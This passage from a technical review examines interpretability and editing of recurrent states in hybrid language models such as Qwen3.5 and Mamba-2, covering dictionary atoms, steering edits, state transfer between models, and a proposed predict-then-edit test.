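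The predictions fitted the measured changes with a median R² of 0.98 across eight atoms, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. A check on 50 atoms gave the same figure. The main text says that the formula has no fitted parameters, but the appendix describes fitting a separate scale factor for each combination of prompt, atom and token. Because of these scale factors, the high R² may mostly show that larger edits have proportionally larger effects. Even with them, the fit was good only for the highest-ranked tokens, and R² fell to about 0.05 for the token ranked 50th.

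A further test used 2,000 single-position edits, each designed to raise a chosen token's score. It rose in 84.6% of cases, but the correlation between predicted and measured changes was only 0.16, and the pooled R² was about zero (−0.06 in the appendix). The formula therefore usually predicts the direction of an effect but not its size. On Mamba-2 and Qwen3.5-4B, its R² was slightly negative.

### Erasing atoms and steering text

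The erasure test removed one atom's contribution at 150 positions where it was active. The log probability of the token that this atom most promotes fell by a median of 0.116 nats, which is a drop of about 11% in probability. The paper had chosen that token because deletion lowered its probability more than any other's, so some decline was likely unless the test used new positions. The token's median rank was about 68,000 before the edit and 77,000 after it, so the model would not have produced it either way. Adding the same atom at 150 positions where it wasn't active had no significant effect, even at four times its normal strength.

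The generation edits had a more visible effect. Each edit targeted a token that the model initially ranked between 100 and 1,000, and wrote a direction favouring that token at three consecutive positions, at three times the size of the layer's own write. The target token then appeared in all 300 continuations of 20 tokens, compared with 33.3% without the edit. The edit never produced tokens that initially ranked much lower. Doubling its strength made it less effective, and the same method had no effect in Mamba-2.

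The direction used in these edits comes from the head's output matrix and the target token's output vector. The edits use no atoms, so they don't test the dictionary. They show that adding a vector to S can push the model towards a word, which someone could do without knowing anything about what S contained.

Another experiment, in layer 9 of Qwen3.5-4B, did use atoms. Amplifying the atoms most active at sentence boundaries reduced line breaks from 16.8 to 11.2 per 400 tokens, while amplifying a random atom raised them to 19.0. So the atoms affect behaviour, but describing them as sentence-boundary atoms doesn't explain why amplifying them reduces line breaks. In a different head, amplifying the atoms most active on proper nouns barely changed the share of capitalised words.

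The atoms also depend on the random starting point of training. The split between atoms that resembled writes and atoms that didn't was similar across training runs, but fewer than 1% of the individual atoms recurred with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Since a state can be decomposed into outer products in many ways, a label for one atom may describe only the decomposition that one run found.

### Moving a whole state to another model

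Researchers can also replace an entire state, which requires no dictionary. Villani (2026), in *LatentPort*, moved states from Qwen3.5-4B to Qwen3.5-9B. The larger model uses wider vectors between layers, but both models have the same number of recurrent states, and the states have the same shape. The 4B model processed 4,096 tokens of a book, and the 9B model then continued the text without having processed those tokens.

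Villani also gave the 9B model the 4B model's attention cache, converted by a learned map. With this cache alone, the 9B model's loss was 3.12 nats per token, barely better than the 3.25 it had with no context. When Villani also copied the recurrent states and convolution buffers, the loss fell to 2.29, compared with 2.16 when the 9B model read the book itself. A converted cache and states from the wrong book gave 3.32, so the transferred cache and states contained information about the particular text.

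Villani also trained a map to make the 4B model's states resemble those the 9B model would have produced. The map lowered the relative reconstruction error from 0.67 to 0.50, but predictions were worse than with plain copying. In a second experiment that separated the components, converting only the recurrent states raised the loss by 0.028. As in Ma and colleagues' experiments, the distance between two states was a poor guide to their effect on predictions.

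In November 2026, *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* reported transfers in both directions between Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.8-27B. Each model has 48 recurrent layers with 48 states per layer. The translator either copies a state S unchanged or replaces it with A S B, where A and B are matrices fitted for each head. The table shows the results when Qwen3.8-27B took over a conversation from Qwen3.5-27B. The divergence compares its predictions after the transfer with its predictions after reading the text itself, and the last column gives its recall of access codes hidden in long texts.

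| What Qwen3.8-27B received | KL divergence | Codes recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Converted cache and copied states | 0.019 | 100% |
| Converted cache and corrected states | 0.016 | 100% |
| Converted cache and empty states | 0.283 | 0% |
| Corrected states and empty cache | 0.641 | 0% |

Qwen3.8-27B needs both the attention cache and the recurrent states to recall a code. With empty states, it began a new system message in 237 of 300 answers to reading questions because it no longer tracked its position in the conversation. This would prevent it from recalling a code even if the cache contained the whole code, so the model's need for the states doesn't show that they hold half of each code.

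Experiments on Kimi Linear help separate the two. Here the translator had to construct the states because the source model had no recurrent layers. An early version recalled only 13% of the codes. Giving Kimi Linear its own correct states in all 20 recurrent layers didn't improve recall, which was 3%. Correcting the cache of a single attention layer raised recall to 100%. The exact digits therefore came from the attention cache in this hybrid.

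Copying states can also transfer quirks in how the source model answers. Qwen3.5-27B starts 32% of its answers to the reading questions with a space, which Qwen3.8-27B never does without copied states. With states copied from Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.8-27B did so in 28% of its answers, and the correction reduced this to zero. With corrected states from Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.5-27B refused to reveal 6 of 100 access codes. When the models read the text themselves, Qwen3.5-27B refuses none and Qwen3.8-27B refuses 2.

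### What a successful transfer shows

Successful copying without adjustment is evidence that matching heads in the two models use similar directions for keys and values. If the second model's keys and queries were all rotated by the same amount, its own outputs would be unchanged, but its queries would retrieve the wrong values from a copied state. Villani suggests that shared pretraining may explain the similarity. Plain copying can be harmful between less similar models. States copied from Qwen3.8-27B to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next gave a divergence of 3.90 before further training.

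But a transfer can work without anyone interpreting the entries, just as a person can copy a file without being able to read it. The result would be the same whether the states were stores of key-value pairs, functions fitted to the context or running results of a computation, as long as both models used them in the same way. The control with the wrong book shows that the transferred material is specific to a text, but not which facts it contains or where they are.

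A more selective transfer can narrow this down. *Who Asks, Who Answers* ran Qwen3.5-9B on two prompts with the same eight key-value pairs but questions about different keys, and copied the states of three neighbouring recurrent layers from one prompt to the other just before the last token. In 99% of cases, the model then answered the question from the prompt that the states came from. Copying the states of either of two earlier groups of layers had no effect, and neither did replacing only the input to the three layers at the last token.

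So these states contained the identity of the key that the question asked about, and a later attention layer used it to find the value. This is more specific than anything the transfers between models show. But the experiment replaced every head in three layers at once, so it doesn't show where in the states the information is. It also doesn't distinguish a memory from a computation, because the question and the start of the answer both name the key, and the layers may just have stored a recently mentioned word.

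### Exact recall without use

Even a matrix with known contents may not give the model usable facts. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) used the delta rule to build an external memory for Qwen3.5 models. Each value was the average change that a sentence such as "My dog's name is Pepper" caused in the model's internal vectors, and each key described the topic of the conversation. Reading with a stored key returned its value exactly.

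In later conversations, the memory added what it retrieved to the model's internal vectors. At most 15% of replies used the fact properly, compared with at least 96% when the fact was in the prompt. At higher strengths, the model often just repeated the dog's name. But the memory was selective, since about 98% of replies to unrelated prompts didn't change. Jumle suggests that a fixed average loses what attention would compute anew for each question. The failure shows why a correct read should be followed by a test of whether the model uses the content, but it isn't evidence about the recurrent layers' own states, because this memory lies outside those layers.

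### Predict one read, then change it

A model with hand-set weights shows what complete success would look like. Peng and colleagues chose the weights for a proof about what RWKV-7 can compute. Each token replaces one column of S with a vector identifying that token, so the state holds a fixed number of recent tokens, one per column. Anyone who knows the scheme can read a token from S and change it without affecting the others.

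In a trained model, a researcher has to discover the scheme and then show that it is right. A convincing test would again need a pretrained model with only recurrent layers. The researcher could first study the model on as many texts as needed. Then, given only the state left by a new text, and no queries from that text, the researcher would have to predict what particular heads will return when the model is asked where Anna lives.

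A colleague would then ask the question, record the actual queries and multiply S by them. The prediction has to be made before the queries are recorded, since anyone can calculate S q once q is known. After the values' shared mean is subtracted, the prediction should also match this state better than it matches states from other texts.

The second half of the test is to change Anna's city and nothing else. A full-strength delta-rule write also changes what other keys retrieve if they overlap with the key being written. In the two-pair example, the state S = [[1, −0.75], [0, 1.25]] stores both pairs exactly. Changing the value under k₁ = (1, 0) from (1, 0) to (0, 2) requires a difference of (−1, 2). Writing that difference along k₁ gives the right result for k₁, but it also changes the read with k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) from (0, 1) to (−0.6, 2.2).

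The edit should instead use a vector r that has a dot product of 1 with k₁ and 0 with k₂. Here r = (1, −0.75), and the new state is

S + (−1, 2) rᵀ = [[0, 0], [2, −0.25]]

A read with k₁ now returns (0, 2), and a read with k₂ still returns (0, 1). With 128-dimensional keys, an edit can protect at most 127 independent directions in this way. In a fuller state, the researcher would have to choose which other reads to protect and check the rest for side effects.

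The researcher would make this edit after the text and before the question, in every head where the reading had located Anna's city. The model should then give the new city for Anna, with no change to its answers about Ben or its predictions on unrelated questions. An edit of equal size along a direction unrelated to Anna should not change the city the model gives for her. If the model gives the new city even though the original prediction was wrong, the edit has only steered the output, as the generation edits did.
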